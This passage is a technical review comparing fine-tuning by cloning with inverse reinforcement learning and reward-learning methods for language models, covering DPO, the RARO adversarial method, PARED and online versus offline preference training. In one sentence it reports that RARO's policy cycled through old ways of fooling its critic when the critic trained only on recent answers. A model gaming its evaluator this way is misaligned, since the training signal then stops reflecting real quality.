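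Joshi and colleagues do not call their method IRL because it does not pick out a single reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. They argue that demonstrations alone cannot identify such a reward. Their learner instead hedges across all the rewards that might be true, much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. It more closely resembles a 2007 algorithm by Syed and Schapire.

The theorem is not very informative about large pretrained models. For a neural network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ can be as large as $32N$ bits. With a billion parameters, the theorem's bound would require about 3.5 trillion demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 10%. The cloning bound for a policy network of the same size would require 1.3 trillion, so neither bound explains why fine-tuning works with a few thousand examples. A direct implementation would also need time and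 memory proportional to the number of candidate rewards, which is infeasible for a neural network.

Pretraining matters even more. In the first construction, the clone's answers to new questions are unrelated to its answers to old ones. A pretrained model starts with strong priors about new questions, and after thousands of demonstrations that all answer 0, it would presumably answer 0 again. Joshi and colleagues leave the role of pretraining open and report no experiments. They prove that a model can have low cross-entropy without giving good answers at all, but they don't show that this happens in practice.

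### The fine-tuned model as a reference policy

SFT models are also the usual reference policies for reinforcement learning on language models. The training objective for a question $q$ is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a,q)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big),$$

where $a$ is a complete answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, include a short derivation of the solution. Define

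$$\pi^*(a\mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,\exp\big(r(a,q)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(q)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(q)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy times an exponential of the reward, the same form as the distribution fitted in relative entropy IRL. Text has no lucky transitions, so the problem they cause does not arise.

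Suppose the SFT model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the wrong answer falls almost to zero. In both cases, the first right answer remains three times as probable as the second, because both get the same reward. The SFT model's habits of phrasing therefore persist among answers with equal reward, and any answer it would never give still has zero probability.

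Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(a,q) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)} + \beta\log Z(q).$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.48 for either right answer and −0.52 for the wrong one. The difference is 1, which matches the difference in reward. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question, each pair labelled with the answer people preferred. $\log Z(q)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. The Bradley–Terry model of human choice gives the better answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, of winning the comparison. DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, without training a separate reward model.

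Human preferences contain information that the demonstrations lack, so a reward fitted to preferences can add to what the SFT model has already learned. A reward fitted to the same demonstrations as the SFT model would add much less, and it would be zero if the SFT model already matched the demonstrations on every feature.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

Researchers have experimented with rewards inferred from demonstrations since at least 2024. Swamy and colleagues cite four studies in which interactive training on demonstrations outperformed plain next-token prediction, including a 2024 study by Wulfmeier and colleagues. In another of the four, Sun and van der Schaar trained an IRL-style classifier. According to Cai and colleagues, the classifier worked well as a reward for picking the best of several sampled answers.

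Cai and colleagues took on a harder problem, in which the data contain questions and expert answers but leave out the reasoning in between, which is most of the behaviour. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the same answer through an enormous number of chains of reasoning, and the likelihood of the answer is a sum over all of them. That sum is impractical to compute, so ordinary cloning skips the reasoning and trains the model to answer immediately.

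RARO is a form of adversarial imitation in which one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. In the two mathematical tasks, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The critic receives 1 for a correct identification and 0.55 for a tie. A critic that cannot tell the answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing, so declaring a tie earns it more.

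Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a large collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, the demonstrations are about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judges whether the model's poem is better than the human one. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Countdown and DeepMath and the percentage win rate for poetry.

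| Task | Parameters | Starting model | SFT | Best other method | RARO | RL with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry | 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
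| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO ranked first in every row among the methods that learn only from demonstrations. In Countdown, the trained model also showed the backtracking that language models supposedly lack. In one sample, it tried and rejected 19 combinations of 19, 11, 48 and 6 before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Although it could not delete its failed attempts, it could write "too high" and try again.

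### Was the fine-tuned baseline a fair one?

Cai and colleagues trained the SFT baseline on eight H100 processors at every model size, but used 16 for RARO at the two smaller sizes and 32 at the largest. They do not give SFT's running time, so the total difference in computation is unknown, but RARO also had to generate 16 answers to each question. Tuning was uneven too. The published settings list one SFT configuration for all tasks and sizes, whereas RARO's tie rewards and the balance between its two roles vary by task. For both methods, the researchers kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation questions.

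More computing power might not have helped this clone much, because it never learned to reason. Its accuracy on Countdown was 40.7% however many tokens it could use. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 61.3% with 4,096. Cloning was therefore better with a 256-token limit, and RARO's lead came from using extra tokens to improve its answers.

On DeepMath, the SFT models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored slightly below the models they started from, so they are a weak baseline. A stronger one uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. By Jensen's inequality, the average log-probability it rewards is a lower bound on the log-likelihood that a reasoning clone would maximise, so the method comes close to cloning with the reasoning included. At 7 billion parameters it reached 49.3%, which is 8.2 points behind RARO, while SFT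 was 15.2 points behind. On Countdown it scored only 2.2%, perhaps because the starting model's reasoning was too poor to learn from.

DeepMath also comes with example reasoning, which the researchers discarded for every method because RARO cannot use it. This is a fair test of learning from answers alone, but someone who has the reasoning would want to compare against a clone trained on it before concluding that a learned reward is better.

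On DeepMath, the task of RARO's critic may have been easier than the general description suggests. The demonstrations are only final answers, and the critic sees the expert's answer next to the policy's. It could therefore work as an answer checker, declaring a tie when the two match and otherwise trying to identify the expert's. The poetry results are better evidence for a learned reward because no two poems match. However, they depend on a single judge, GPT-5, which also wrote the prompts, and even the largest model lost three quarters of its comparisons.

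Small changes to the method also erased its lead over SFT, which scored 35.7% on DeepMath at 1.5 billion parameters. RARO's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% when the critic judged answers without reasoning first. It fell to 35.4% when the critic trained only on recent answers, because the policy could then cycle through old ways of fooling the critic that it no longer detected. As with GAIL in the control benchmarks, the result of a comparison with cloning depends as much on the details of the adversarial method as on the idea behind it.

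After training, the critic can still be used to choose among sampled answers. When it picked the winner from 16 answers in a knockout tournament, the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, but the win rate for poetry stayed at 25%. Cai and colleagues also found that the critic may choose very different answers at different points in training, and that it is hard to extract a stable set of criteria from it. The critic is a good training signal for this policy on this task, but it does not yet provide a description of what experts value that could be used elsewhere.

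### Rewards that people can read, and rewards for every token

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, aim for a reward that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response by a small set of features and trains a lightweight classifier on only those features to separate demonstrations from the model's own samples. They report improvements from using the reward to choose among sampled answers and from using it in adversarial reinforcement learning, both for models with prior SFT and for models without it. The improvement after SFT is more interesting for this comparison because it suggests that SFT had left something in the demonstrations unlearned. Restricting the reward to a few features is also a practical version of the small reward class that Joshi and colleagues assume.

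*Beyond Imitation* (2025) starts from the cloned model instead. It proves that SFT over tokens, without discounting, is equivalent to a reduced form of the IQ-Learn objective, so every fine-tuned model contains a reward for each token. The paper extracts that reward and uses it to train the same model further with reinforcement learning. Since the fine-tuned model is already soft-optimal for this reward, any improvement must come from some other aspect of the further training, such as omitting the entropy bonus so that the model concentrates probability on its most probable answers.

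### Why a detour through a reward can help

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes IRL from demonstrations as the SFT objective with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. It says that cloning usually generalises less well than IRL, and supports this with the old error bound that grows with the square of the horizon. That bound is a poor argument against SFT, because SFT uses log loss and shares its parameters across tokens. The constraint is a more likely source of any advantage for IRL, but it excludes no policy if the reward can be any function, because every clone is soft-optimal for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities.

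Swamy and colleagues start from this puzzle and mostly study preference data, where the two routes are easy to compare. The offline route trains the policy directly on recorded preferences, as DPO does. The online route first trains a reward model on the same preferences, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores for new answers the policy generates. The reward model's only information comes from the preferences, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the online route can therefore lose information from the preferences but cannot add any.

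They prove that, under ideal conditions, learning a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. The reward models must be exactly the functions that sum a policy's log-probabilities over an answer, and both stages of training must find the true optimum. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of the best-fitting policy, and the soft-optimal policy for that reward is that same policy. They prove a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, a method from 2024, treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. In a linear version of SPIN, the samples cancel out on average, so the expected update is identical to SFT's. Training on the model's own samples is therefore not enough by itself to beat cloning.

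Training a reward model first does help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using human preferences between summaries. They used DPO for both the offline and online routes to rule out differences between algorithms. In the online route, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both routes started from the same SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps with the same settings, and the researchers spent a lot of time tuning the offline one. The online route still won clearly, with GPT-4o as the judge, but it used more computation in total because it also required training a reward model and generating the summaries.

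They then tested the explanations that others had proposed.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| Offline training fails to stay close to the reference policy | The gap remained with the same regulariser in both routes |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely helped |
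| Reward models benefit more from varied data | The online step still improved a DPO policy when all the data came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | True in their tests, but it leaves open why, given the same starting network and data |

Reward models that score a whole answer predicted held-out preferences better than those that add up a score for each token. They were also better at picking the best of several new summaries. So the difference was already present on familiar data, before the models had to generalise to new answers.

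Their explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. Although the reward model and the policy have nearly the same number of parameters, training tends to find simple functions first, and a simple reward may fit the preferences when no simple policy does. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline training searches all policies. On this account, the constraint that looked empty narrows the search. The explanation also agrees with older advice from Osa and colleagues to learn the policy or the reward, whichever is more compact.

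In a maze, for example, a few trips that reach the exit without passing through walls are enough to learn what counts as success, but learning the policy directly takes examples of the right direction in every cell. One can compute those directions from the definition of success, but that requires planning, which is what reinforcement learning does.

If this explanation is right, the online route should lose its advantage when recognising a good answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first used summaries of only two words, which require almost no planning, and the online step improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most. They then replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the right order. A model that could compute this score would have to know the human summary,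 so it could write that summary out. The online step gave no improvement in this test, although a second pass of offline training still raised the score slightly.

These are good tests, but both changed more than the difficulty of recognition. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences instead of people. ROUGE-L depends on a reference summary that the reward model doesn't receive, so the reward model in that test may have been poor. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized reward models did. This also supports the claim that recognizing a good summary is simple in this task, though it doesn't measure how hard it is to write one.

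The explanation also predicts that the gap will close with unlimited data, since enough examples would determine the right policy directly. In the summarisation data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points at every size tested, so if the prediction is right, offline training would need much more data than that to catch up. Nobody has published the same set of controls for demonstrations. RARO's results are compatible with the explanation, but they can't separate the effect of a simpler reward from the benefit of learning to reason. A direct test would give SFT and an IRL method the same demonstrations, reasoning included, and vary how hard it is to recognise a good answer.
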